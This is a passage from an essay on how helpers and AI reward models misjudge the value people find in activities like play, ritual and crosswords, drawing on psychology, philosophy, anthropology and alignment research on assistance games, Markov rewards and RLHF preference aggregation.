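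A third experiment varied the efficiency of the path. Tim held a star and jumped towards a box marked with a star. When he only approached the box, none of the 30 viewers thought that jumping was the goal. When he went towards it and then away again, the wasted movement led between 33 and 43 per cent to think so, and adding more rounds made no consistent difference.

Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule:

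P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) · P(goal)

Somebody might want to make any of a vast number of movements for its own sake, so the desire to make any particular one starts with a tiny probability. An ordinary goal, such as fetching a key, starts with a much higher probability, so it remains the more likely explanation unless the movement would be a very odd way to pursue it.

If the analyst who gives play a 1 in 20 chance assumes that a playing child might have any of 1,000 equally likely patterns in mind, the chance that this spiral is the goal starts at 1 in 20,000. If a child who only wanted the key would trace that exact spiral once in a million trips, seeing it on a single trip makes the spiral about 53 times as likely to be the goal as the key alone. The figures are invented, but they show why the spiral was no evidence of a game when the analyst allowed for just two routes.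 A real room offers countless careless routes, and very few are neat spirals.

So the decisive step is to compare the behaviour with everything a careless person might have done, and to keep some probability for goals that are not on the list. Bobu and colleagues' robot kept no probability for unlisted goals, so it treated a perfect demonstration as noise. Most of Schachner and Carey's participants came up with a new goal instead, though not all the same one. About a third of those who saw the empty space invented an outside purpose, and one suggested that Tim was trying to shake water out of his ears.

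Schachner and Carey expect people to infer two goals when someone reaches an ordinary end in a plainly inefficient way. The hopping child, for example, wants to get the key and also wants to hop. But we learn little from this inference about how much the child wants either. Even if fifty people agree that Tim meant to jump, we can't tell from their agreement whether he would give up something else he wants in order to do it.

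### Gestures and shared detours

A movement with no physical purpose might be a message, as when someone waves another person over. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) had people watch a dot that represented a walker seen from above. The further the path departed from the shortest one, the more likely people thought the walker was to be signalling to someone overhead (a correlation of 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication). In another study, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale when barriers explained the detours, though the walker's movements were the same.

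According to Royka and colleagues, inefficiency alone does not convince people that a movement has no physical goal. Someone who zigzags towards a door wastes steps but is still plainly going to the door. People look for movements that hardly anyone would make in pursuit of a physical goal, and repeating an ordinary movement is an easy way to produce one. They also consider whether anyone is there to receive a message. If nobody is, they tend to assume that the movement is its own goal.

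These intuitions also appear outside the United States. Royka and colleagues showed videos of a woman's hand movements to Americans and to the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, and asked whether someone else was in the room with her. When the movements were both unusual and repeated, Americans answered yes on 95 per cent of trials and the Tsimane' on 79 per cent. When the movements were ordinary, both groups usually said she was alone. But when asked directly which of two movements was communicative, the Tsimane' chose the unusual one only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for Americans. Royka and colleagues warn that the groups may have understood the task differently.

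They suggest that people recognise ritual when neither a physical purpose nor a message explains the behaviour. This account must be incomplete, because an isolated act with no visible purpose could also be a mistake. People can often tell a rite from a mistake because others do it too.

Even infants seem to draw social conclusions from inefficient behaviour. Bas and Mascaro (2023), in *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, showed 32 fifteen-month-olds animations of two shapes taking the same winding path to a target. One was in a maze and had to wind, while the other was in open space and could have taken a more efficient route. A third shape either watched them both or followed each in turn, and later approached one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. When the third shape had only watched, they looked longer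 if it approached the inefficient shape (17.5 seconds against 10.1). When it had followed, they looked longer if it approached the efficient shape, the one in the maze (21.4 seconds against 14.0). The infants apparently expected an observer to prefer the efficient shape, but a follower to prefer the shape whose pointless detour it had shared.

Bas and Mascaro explain the result by arguing that two people may both take the shortest way independently, but are unlikely to take the same needless detour by chance. The result needs repeating, because the study had only 16 infants in each condition, all from large French cities. The infants may also have reacted to how predictable the shapes were rather than how efficient. Still, the reasoning is sound, and it applies directly to a procession. One family that carries a lamp the long way round a temple may be lost, but separate mistakes are not a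 plausible explanation when forty families take the same route. A model that fits each family's movements separately leaves out the fact that they share a route, so it treats them as forty unrelated bad planners.

Copying an action does not prove that people value it. Children readily imitate steps that contribute nothing to a result, a tendency psychologists call overimitation. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, showed 101 children aged three to six how to get a sticker out of a puzzle box, including one useless step. They expected the children to copy that step more often if two people had coordinated to perform it, because a joint performance might look more like a custom. The children copied it about as often after watching one person as after watching two.

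Children may copy in this way for several reasons. Some may believe that the step helps to open the box. Others may take it as the proper way to do things, and in studies that Rizvanović and colleagues review, children copied useless steps more when adults described them as a convention. Children may also want to be like the person they are watching. In another reviewed study, four- and five-year-olds were more likely to use an inefficient method while the person who had shown it was in the room, and tended to use the efficient one when left alone.

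An analyst who assumes that children overimitate, or copy unnecessary steps, only because they are confused would give no value to a custom. Assuming that they always do it out of preference would mean counting a false belief about how a box works as something the child enjoys. Testing whether the child repeats the step when alone doesn't settle the matter, because a child who does it to take part with someone else has no reason to do it in an empty room.

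### Whether play pays off later

Preschoolers explore more when something puzzles them, and they learn from what they find, so play might look wasteful only because its benefits come later, through learning. Chu and Schulz, who have contributed to that research, doubt that this explains the extra effort children made in their experiments. Their search tasks don't settle the question, because a ball hidden among twelve drawers gives a curious child more to find out than a ball in the only drawer. The spiral is better evidence because the stickers were in plain view, and walking round them a fifth time could not tell a child anything about where the stickers were.

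Chu and Schulz propose that play rewards thinking more than learning. Someone who explores only in sensible ways will miss whatever those ways can't reach. A pointless rule, such as crossing the room without touching the floor, forces a child to make plans that no practical task would require, and a few of those plans may turn out to be useful. Chu and Schulz call this idea speculative, and they did not measure any later benefit.

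If the theory is right that walking round a spiral makes children more inventive, a value for the game inferred from their choices would be too low, since a five-year-old presumably isn't playing it for that reason. A school that accepted the theory could make the opposite mistake by replacing the game with a lesson in creative problem-solving and counting the change as an improvement even if the children hated it.

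## When the value is in the doing and a helper finishes the job

A helper can do harm by giving people the result of something they wanted to do themselves, as a school can by replacing a game with a lesson.

Suppose a woman has a crossword with 10 clues. Solving each clue herself is worth 1 to her, having a filled grid is worth 1, and the effort of solving all 10 subtracts 5. If she solves the whole puzzle, she gets 10 + 1 − 5 = 6. If a helper fills in the whole grid for her, she gets 1.

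An outcome-only model counts the filled grid and the effort but gives the solving no value. It scores the puzzle at 1 − 5 = −4 for her when she works alone and at 1 when the helper does the work, so it predicts that she gains 5 from the help, when she actually loses 5. The model also can't explain why she picked up the puzzle. An analyst could fix that by raising the value of the grid to 11, which gives the right total when she works alone. The predicted gain would still be 5, because the helper saves her the same effort whatever the grid is worth.

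| | She solves it | The helper fills it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only model, grid worth 1 | −4 | 1 | +5 |
| Outcome-only model, grid worth 11 | 6 | 11 | +5 |
| The woman herself | 6 | 1 | −5 |

If the model values the completed grid at 1, it undervalues the crossword. A value of 11 instead wrongly attributes the pleasure of solving to the result, and her habit of doing crosswords is no evidence against it. That value would be correct for a neighbour who finds the clues a chore and wants a completed grid to enter a prize draw. He works through the puzzle just as she does, but he would be delighted if the helper finished it for him.

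### Obstacles people choose to have

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", which explains why the woman and the helper are at cross purposes. In his longer definition, players aim at some state of affairs, the rules forbid more efficient ways of reaching it, and the players accept the rules only because they make the activity possible. Golfers, for example, accept that they can't carry the ball to the hole because otherwise they wouldn't be playing golf.

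In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, Suits distinguishes three goals in playing a game. The "prelusory" goal is one that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as having the right letters in a crossword's squares. The "lusory" goal is to win, which makes sense only within the game, and for a crossword it means working out the answers from the clues. The player's reason for taking part, perhaps to pass the time on a train, lies outside the game. By filling in the squares, the helper achieves the prelusory goal but prevents the player from achieving the lusory one.

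In *Games and the art of agency*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen rejects this as a complete definition because some role-playing games seem to have no obstacles, but he keeps it as a description of one important kind of play. He points out that marathon runners won't take a taxi to the finish line, which shows that they don't simply want to be there. Crossword solvers likewise ignore the printed solution. If a solver could freely copy the answers but doesn't, solving must be worth more to her than the effort it takes. Revealed preference can therefore detect the value of the process, as long as somebody records the shortcut she turned down, which newspaper sales records would not include.

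Nguyen then distinguishes two kinds of play. In achievement play, people want to win, either for its own sake or for the prize. In striving play, they adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. He once took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment, and he imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone. He could sensibly refuse because the lessons would spoil their evenly matched games, even though he tries his hardest to beat her when they play. An observer who saw only the matches would conclude that he wants to win, and might give him the lessons as a present.

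The party game Bag on Your Head is a starker example. The players put paper bags over their heads, blunder about and try to pull off each other's bags. The last person with a bag on wins, and the best part is watching how long that person takes to realise they have won. An analyst who applied inverse reinforcement learning to the players' movements would infer that they want to keep their bags on. That would be correct for the ten minutes or so that the game lasts, but a helper who acted on it by taping the bags down would ruin the party. This difficulty differs from the one that Armstrong and Mindermann raised, in which many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

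Striving play doesn't have to be for its own sake. Someone may run marathons to stay fit, and Nguyen counts that as striving too. The fitness comes from the running, so taking a taxi to the finish line would remove that benefit along with any fun. A helper can therefore do harm by finishing the job even when the person's motive is entirely practical.

### The same ending, reached in different ways

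Economists have terms for this difference. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) distinguishes a "culmination outcome", which is the end state alone, from a "comprehensive outcome", which also includes how it came about and who chose it. His example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair but wouldn't rush to take it, even though they would end up in the same chair either way. Elsewhere he contrasts a person who fasts with a person who has nothing to eat. Both go hungry, but only someone who could have eaten is fasting, so a relief worker who recorded only calories would miss the difference and bring them both a meal.

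The outcome-only model observes only end states, so it misses the value of the activity itself. When two routes lead to the same end state, the value of that state cancels out, as the key's did for the hopping child, and the model always recommends the route that takes less effort. Its error is the difference between what the two routes are worth to the person before effort is subtracted. For the crossword that difference is 10, so the model predicts a gain of 5 when the person actually loses 5.

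Outcome-only models make the opposite error, undervaluing help, when people dislike the process for reasons other than effort. The guest at the garden party would be embarrassed to grab the best chair, so being led to it is worth more to them than the few steps it saves. Someone who finds it humiliating to ask a relative for money gains more from an automatic payment than being spared the effort of a phone call. The models are therefore biased against activities people like doing, including nearly all play, rather than against activity in general.

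Rituals are more varied, because the form matters in all of them but who performs it matters only in some. In many traditions, families pay a priest to recite prayers on their behalf. These families would welcome a helper who did the reciting, but not one who called it unnecessary because the ending is already known.

### Filling the grid, asking and holding back

A helper who can't tell the woman from her neighbour needs some way to decide what to do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes helping as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot infers it from what it observes, as a Bayesian analyst would. The robot should help satisfy the person's wants rather than adopt them, so if it sees someone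 make coffee every morning, it should help them get coffee without wanting any itself.

The reward in an assistance game can depend on the state of the world, the person's action and the robot's action. It can therefore differ depending on whether she or the robot writes in the answer, even though the grid looks the same afterwards.

Let p be the probability that the robot is helping the woman, who likes solving, and not the neighbour, who wants the prize draw. Filling the grid is worth 5 to the neighbour and −5 to the woman, so its expected gain is 5 − 10p. Holding back gains nothing. Suppose that asking always gets an honest answer, but the interruption reduces the gain by 0.5. The robot then fills the grid only for the neighbour, so the expected gain from asking is 5(1 − p) − 0.5.

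With these numbers, the robot should fill the grid if p is below 0.1, ask if p is between 0.1 and 0.9, and hold back if p is higher. The analyst who gave play a 1 in 20 chance in the hopping child example would fall in the first range. At that probability, the expected gain is 4.5 from filling the grid and 4.25 from asking, so a well-meaning robot that was correctly uncertain would still write in the answers.

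Uncertainty isn't enough if the robot's list of features covers only the letters in the squares. It may ask which letters she wants, but it will never ask whether she wants help.

The robot could also gather evidence without asking questions, by leaving the answers face down on the table and seeing whether she turns them over. It could also offer less help than finishing the puzzle. Suppose she has solved nine clues and can't get the tenth. Giving her the answer is worth 1, because it completes the grid. Giving her a hint that lets her solve the clue is worth 1.5, which is 1 for the solving plus 1 for the grid, minus the usual 0.5 for effort.

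People may act inefficiently to show a robot what they value. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. But the robot would take that as a clear preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but a robot that interprets the choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot in this position has to consider that a person making an odd choice may be teaching it, as well as that they may be making a mistake or playing.

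The calculation assumes that the person and the robot have agreed in advance what such signals mean, but a child who hops has made no such agreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to deal with coordination problems that their optimal solution leaves aside.

### Rewards without a memory

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can act optimally in such a game by tracking only the current state and its own beliefs about the reward. If the person cares about something that happened earlier, the state has to include it. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show what can go wrong when it doesn't in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They study Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depend on the current state, the action and sometimes the next state, but not on anything earlier. They prove that for some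 tasks, no Markov reward ranks the right behaviour above the wrong behaviour.

One of their examples is to keep moving in the same direction around a grid, where any of the four directions will do. A drummer in a procession shows the difficulty with less arithmetic. The drummer plays two beats, each high or low, and custom requires only that they match. The state records whether it is the first beat or the second. Let a high first beat earn a and a low one b, and let a high second beat earn c and a low one d. The four possible performances then earn:

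- high, high: a + c
- low, low: b + d
- high, low: a + d
- low, high: b + c

The two correct performances together earn a + b + c + d, the same total as the two incorrect ones. So no choice of numbers can make each correct performance earn more than each incorrect one. If the correct ones tie for first place, the incorrect ones tie with them.

Many rules in games and rituals have this form. Players have to take turns, or mustn't say a word that someone has already said, and worshippers who set off clockwise have to keep going clockwise.

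The usual reply is that the state leaves out too much. If it also includes the first beat, a reward of 1 for a matching second beat solves the problem. But including the full history can require a lot of data. A drummer who plays 20 beats can produce more than a million different sequences, and an analyst who let the reward depend on the whole sequence would have to learn a value for each. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards based on history partly for this reason. Adding a single fact, such as whether the current beat matches the last, requires little extra data, but the analyst must already know that the custom is about matching.

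It is hard to say how often real activities run into this limit. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in tiny environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting Markov rewards could not express some of the tasks. Markov rewards could express a smaller share of the tasks when the acceptable ways of behaving were less alike. Random tasks are a poor guide to customs, though, because people must be able to remember and teach customs. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that these results are counterexamples and not a general test, and cites three later papers that give exact conditions for particular kinds of task. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that, for any one task in a small environment, either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

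The crossword example doesn't reach the limit, because a reward of 1 each time the woman works out an answer depends only on what she is doing at that moment. The reward would need to take earlier events into account only if she may have seen the solution, since copying and solving look alike on paper. The outcome-only model fails before reaching that limit because it ignores actions, which is much easier to fix.

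### Mountaineers

In the crossword example, solving is pleasant. The economist Loewenstein (1999), in *Because It Is There*, chose a harder case for utility theory, serious mountaineering, which people pursue despite great hardship and don't seem to enjoy while they are doing it. The Guardian's *Hedonism is overrated* quotes his description of it as "unrelenting misery from end to end". Climbers' diaries describe frostbite, hunger, fear and the boredom of waiting for hours in a small, smelly tent for the weather to clear. Loewenstein looked for the explanation in motives other than pleasure, including prestige, self-image, mastery, meaning and the urge to finish what one has started.

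The University of Arkansas' *Why Do Consumers Risk Their Lives to Climb Mountains* summarises a study which found that climbers' satisfaction comes mostly from things other than being on the summit, such as months of preparation and pride in handling danger well. A helicopter ride to the top would not provide these. One of the researchers says in the University of Mississippi's *Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (2025) that mitigating the danger "is the major reward for them". People who take large risks have a reason to describe themselves as careful, so these accounts may flatter them a little. The summit matters too, since climbers close to the top find it hard to turn back in bad weather.

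Danger complicates the helper's job. *A Plea for Risk* argues that the risks of mountaineering can be part of what justifies it, a stronger claim than that climbers enjoy managing them. On either view, a helper who removed all the danger would leave climbers with no risks to manage. Climbers would probably welcome a better weather forecast, because they still decide how to respond to it, but they probably wouldn't welcome a handrail up the whole face.

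People can value doing an activity without valuing every hour of it. A climber might happily skip four days of waiting in a tent and still refuse a helicopter to the summit. Someone who knew only that climbers value "the climb" couldn't predict this.

### The Balinese cockfight

*Deep Play* (Geertz, 2005), an anthropologist's essay first published in 1972, takes its title from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who used the term for gambling at stakes so high that it makes no sense to take part. In Bentham's example, a man with a fortune of 1,000 bets 500 of it at even odds. The 500 he might lose matters more to him than the 500 he might win.

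Economists often assume that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, so doubling a fortune raises utility by as much as halving it lowers it. The bet is then worth as much to the man as having 866 for certain. An adviser who counted only money would cancel the bet and claim a gain of 134 for him, and another 134 for his opponent if he has the same fortune. If the men want something from the match besides money, the adviser is making the same mistake as the crossword helper.

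The authorities in Bali had already tried to cancel cockfights by making them illegal except on a few special occasions. According to Geertz, the elite worried that peasants were gambling away their money and spending time that could have gone into building up the country. Ten days after Geertz arrived in a village in 1958, armed police raided a fight that the villagers were holding to raise money for a school.

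Geertz argues that money in the big cockfights is mainly a symbol of status, and the way men bet supports him. A man almost never bets against a bird from his own kin group, and he usually feels obliged to bet on it. If he is certain it will lose, he may not bet at all. An analyst who treated these bets as forecasts would misread loyalty to kin as confidence that the bird will win.

However, he weakens his own puzzle by adding that wins and losses roughly even out, so regular players' fortunes hardly change. That can't be true of bets on Bentham's scale. A man who staked half his current wealth on each of twenty bets, winning ten and losing ten, would end with less than 6 per cent of what he started with. The stakes must have been a much smaller share of the men's wealth, perhaps because an owner's collaborators shared them. By the same formula, staking 50 costs a man with 1,000 only about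 1.25, so status doesn't have to be worth much to make up for it.

A few of the gamblers did bet mainly for money. Geertz describes them betting on the smaller fights, pawning their land to continue and quickly ruining themselves. The adviser who wanted to cancel the bet would be right about these men, as the crossword helper was right about the neighbour. Later critics objected that Geertz wrote as though all Balinese thought alike. He also leaves open what the women thought the money was worth, since they neither took part in the fights nor watched them.

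### Whether a wider idea of utility explains anything

Geertz concedes in a footnote that even Bentham didn't limit utility to money, and treats the rest as a question of terminology. An economist can add terms to the utility function for status in the cockfight and mastery in the climb, and 10 points for solving the crossword. Sen likewise holds that a suitable form of maximisation can accommodate people who care about process.

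The worry is that if outcomes include every detail of how they came about, no pattern of choice can count against the theory. "The comfortable chair, which I took while others were standing" and "the comfortable chair, which the host gave me" are then different goods, so a guest who accepts one and refuses the other is consistent. With enough detail, no two choices ever involve the same option, and the theory fits the climber, the gambler and the woman with the crossword equally well while predicting nothing about any of them.

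The added terms can be tested if an analyst estimates them from some choices and uses them to predict others. If climbers want status, they should lose interest in climbs that nobody will hear about. If they climb to prove something to themselves, a secret ascent should satisfy them just as much, but learning later that a guide had carried most of the load should spoil it. If people want mastery, a climber should lose interest in a route once it becomes easy, and a striving player like Nguyen should prefer a well-matched opponent to a weak one. A desire for meaning yields much less clear predictions, so it is the easiest motive to add after the fact.

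Status explains less of the cockfight than it seems to. If the winner gains as much honour as the loser loses, each man's expected gain in honour from an evenly matched fight is zero, so it can't compensate him for even the 1.25. Something has to make taking part worthwhile whichever bird wins. Geertz calls it meaning, and claims that it more than makes up for the economic costs. But his main evidence for this is that the men keep betting, which is also what he wants to explain.

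He also reports that people ran roulette, dice and other games of pure chance around the edge of the ring, and that men who fought cocks would have been ashamed to go near them. So a taste for risk alone doesn't explain the big bets. But shame is partly about status, and nobody knows how much the same men would have bet on a fight with no one watching.

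## What reward models learn from ratings

Geertz had to infer what the gamblers wanted from how they bet, but chatbot developers can ask people directly. They usually ask which of two answers is better, and then they train their reward models on these choices.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) argued for this approach. It assumed that a system can learn people's intentions from feedback, and that for many tasks people find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. For example, someone who can't write a sonnet can still say which of two sonnets is better. But an outcome can leave out what people value in an activity, such as the enjoyment of solving a crossword, which a rater can't see in the completed grid.

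### From two answers to a score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a crossword clue. The chatbot drafts two answers, one that gives the word and one that gives a hint. A rater who has never met the user reads both and picks one.

Raters follow the developer's instructions. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, pairs each conversation with two possible replies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reports that raters labelled half of the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) summarises the criterion as "helpful and harmless".

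A rater could judge the hint more helpful, but has to guess whether the user is the woman who likes solving clues or the neighbour who wants to enter the prize draw. The hint wins only if most raters guess the woman. A user who writes "just a hint, please" removes the guesswork, because the reward model scores the answer together with the question.

The rater may be a language model instead of a person. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and describes a shift towards this practice. Researchers justify it by saying that people are expensive, slow or unreliable judges of their own preferences. Some projects use both human and model raters.

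The developer turns these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B = score of A − score of B

This is the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1. If three raters in four choose the word over the hint, the log-odds are ln 3, so the reward model should score the word about 1.1 higher. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the same kind of comparisons.

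### How a strong preference gets lost

Suppose a town asks a chatbot to plan its festival, and the chatbot drafts two plans. In one, people carry a lamp the long way round the temple on foot. In the other, a van takes the lamp and everyone gets home earlier. Out of every five raters, one prefers the walk by 10 points and four prefer the van by 1 point.

On average, the walk is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 more than the van. But if each rater chooses the plan they prefer, 80 per cent choose the van, and the Bradley–Terry model scores the van higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The table compares this group of raters with two others.

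| Raters' preferences | Average value of the walk over the van | Score of the walk over the van |
|---|---|---|
| 20% prefer the walk by 10, 80% the van by 1 | +1.2 | −1.39 |
| 20% prefer the walk by 2, 80% the van by 1 | −0.4 | −1.39 |
| 80% prefer the walk by 1, 20% the van by 10 | −1.2 | +1.39 |

The first two groups make identical choices, although the walk is the better plan for one and the worse for the other. No amount of extra data of this kind would distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always rank options by average value.

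Training can make the loss larger. In the ideal case, it multiplies the chatbot's original odds of giving one answer instead of another by exp(k × the difference in the answers' scores), where k sets how strongly training follows the reward model (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*). Suppose the chatbot originally proposed the walk and the van equally often. With k = 1, the trained chatbot proposes the walk one time in five, which matches the share of raters who want it. With k = 3, it proposes the walk one time in 65.

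Careless raters would help here. If everyone chose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the four in five who slightly prefer the van would pick the walk 27 per cent of the time, and the others would almost always pick it. The walk would then win 42 per cent of the comparisons, and the van's lead in the pooled scores would shrink from 1.39 to 0.34. If the majority preferred the van by less than about 0.5, the walk would come out ahead. But the walk is the better plan on average whenever the majority prefers the van by less than 2.5, so the pooled scores would still rank the plans wrongly between about 0.5 and 2.5.

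### A vote among raters

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with more than two options, the scores give the same ranking as a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of raters who would choose it over each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

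Under this rule, raters can to some extent show how strong a preference is by ranking many options between their favourite and the one they dislike. Suppose the chatbot drafts four more plans, for example with shorter walks. The minority ranks the full walk first and the van last. The majority ranks the van first, the full walk second and the four new plans below them. Now 20 per cent of raters prefer the full walk to the van, and all of them prefer it to each new plan, for an average of 84 per cent. The van averages 80 per cent, because 80 per cent of raters prefer it to each of the other five plans, so the full walk wins. With three new plans instead of four, the two would have tied.

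The winner therefore depends on which other plans the chatbot drafted, even though nobody changed their mind about the walk or the van. The minority also has a reason to put the van last even if it isn't their least favorite. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people may have an incentive to misreport their preferences under Borda counting, as voting theorists have long known.

Pooled scores rank options by average value if opinions are spread in the same way around each option's average. A choice between two similar lunch menus may come close to meeting this condition. A choice between a ritual and a van probably doesn't, because some people care intensely about the ritual and many don't care at all, while hardly anyone has strong feelings about the van.

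The loss can also occur within one person. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the day of the week. Suppose a rater who keeps the Sabbath prefers the answer that helps her finish her work on six days, and on the seventh strongly prefers one that tells her to stop working. If nobody records the day, the reward model scores the working answer higher by ln 6, about 1.79, however strong her preference on the seventh day is.

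The same problem affects anyone in a minority with a strong interest, whether that interest is in fasting, a rare disease or model railways. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

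The same arithmetic favours pastimes that most people enjoy. In the last row of the table, most people mildly enjoy the walk and a few find it unbearable, perhaps because it blocks the road to the hospital. The pooled score favours the walk even though it does more harm than good on average. A popular sport or a national holiday would also benefit, so pooling doesn't undervalue play or ritual as such.

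The average is also a disputable standard, because it assumes that one person's 10 and another person's 1 are on the same scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A system that gave full weight to strong feelings would have to do so even for fanatics and people who exaggerate.

Their remedy is to have the reward model estimate a spread of values for each answer instead of a single score, which can reveal disagreement that the pooled score hides. When they trained such a model on only the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the answers themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in estimated value. The figure was 77 per cent for the harmlessness half. It fell to 53 per cent for the two combined, because the model wasn't given the instruction that the raters had followed.

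A developer can then train the chatbot cautiously, by judging each answer near the bottom of its estimated spread. In one version of their experiment, this cut the share of manipulative prompts for which the reward model preferred a harmful answer from 32 to 13 per cent. How caution would affect the lamp depends on which plan counts as normal. If the town normally uses the van, a cautious system avoids the walk because it looks like a probable small loss. If people have always walked, the same system keeps the walk because the van looks like a possible large loss.

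### What the comparisons are about

Raters can express a view of an activity only if it comes up in the conversations they read. Obi and colleagues sorted 6,501 entries from the HH-RLHF dataset by hand into seven categories of value. They put 37 per cent under information seeking for immediate use and 31 per cent under wisdom and knowledge. Well-being and peace accounted for 6 per cent, and justice and rights for 3 per cent.

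None of the seven categories is for play or worship. Pleasure and joy fall under well-being, along with nutrition, security and environmental sustainability. The coders gave each entry only one category, based on the value they thought dominant. They classed a question about where to get a flu vaccine as information seeking, so they would probably have done the same with a question about when a fast ends or how a knight moves in chess. The 6 per cent therefore does not measure how often people talked about games or festivals.

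Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on the hand-sorted entries and ran it on the whole dataset. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.8 per cent of the conversations ending in replies that raters chose and 33.7 per cent of those ending in replies they rejected, and the other reported shares were just as close. The audit shows what the conversations are about but very little about what raters favour. The two versions of each conversation are identical up to the final reply, and the classifier read only about the first hundred words of each, so it must often have classified the same text twice.

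Two other public datasets lean even further towards information. The classifier put 78 per cent of the first, which comes from an OpenAI project on answering questions with the help of the web, under wisdom and knowledge. It put 67 per cent of the second, which consists of instructions with answers by GPT-4, in the same category. The classifier was least accurate on well-being and empathy, the categories closest to play and ritual.

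The goals of the field may explain some of this imbalance. Leike and colleagues use games as a benchmark because games come with a score. They write that the aim of machine learning is to "go beyond games and improve human lives", and their examples include answering emails, ordering food and running a business. A system that learns a game from its score learns how to win, but winning is only part of the point for a striving player.

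A reward model scores any answer, including one about a festival that no rater has read about. Having few comparisons about festivals therefore doesn't make the model score festivals at zero. If the comparisons don't determine the score, it has to come from what the model learned about other subjects or from its earlier training.

### What audits of reward models have found

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten reward models that anyone can download, most of them near the top of a public ranking. Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "bliss". Another from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity"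 and "discovery".

They also compared the models with people. On a website called EloEverything, 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia, answering the question "Which do you rank higher?" The models scored about 7,500 of the same items as candidates for the greatest thing ever. The rank correlation between a model and the users averaged 0.29, which means they ordered roughly 65 per cent of pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Two models agreed on about 78 per cent of pairs.

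The largest gaps were in nature, technology and sex. The users ranked the universe first and breathing about seventeenth, while the models ranked both around 320th on average, still within the top 5 per cent. Electronics fell from 78th among the users to 3,966th among the models, and human sexual activity from 45th to 5,913th. The models' highest-ranked items were mostly feelings and states of mind, such as unconditional love, hope and happiness.

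Sex is the only example here of an activity that people often value for its own sake, and the models rank it very low, probably for a reason specific to sex. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to give low scores to sexual terms because raters looking for harmless answers reject them, and they find the same pattern for the names of some minority groups. Harmlessness training could also affect rituals that involve fasting or piercing, though it would hardly affect card games. The high scores for bliss and joy also suggest that reward models give some weight to enjoyment.

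The comparison has other weaknesses. The users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures. A person who ranks the universe above breathing is probably thinking of importance or size, not of what they would give up to keep it. Christian and colleagues also suggest that a model that learns only from text may miss what matters to people because they have bodies. If so, the model might undervalue dancing as well as breathing, but they don't report separate results for games, festivals or religious practices.

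Two of their other findings might affect how reward models score such activities, in opposite directions. First, reward models tend to score common words higher. For the question about the best thing ever, all ten models showed this tendency, but only two did once the researchers controlled for how positive each word is. For the greatest thing, the number fell from eight to five. This tendency might slightly lower the score of a local festival with an unusual name.

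The wording of a question can affect which option people choose. Christian and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing between two holidays, one with strong attractions and strong drawbacks and the other with few of either. People tended to pick the first both when asked which they preferred and when asked which they would cancel. Many rituals resemble the first holiday, since they can be both painful and joyful. Raters are usually asked to choose the better answer, so the wording may well favour such rituals.

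### Values from earlier training

Developers build a reward model by adapting an existing language model. In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested how much of the original model remains. They gave 54 versions of the question about the best or worst thing to the same ten reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did. The Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as it should if the rankings reflect what the models treat as good.

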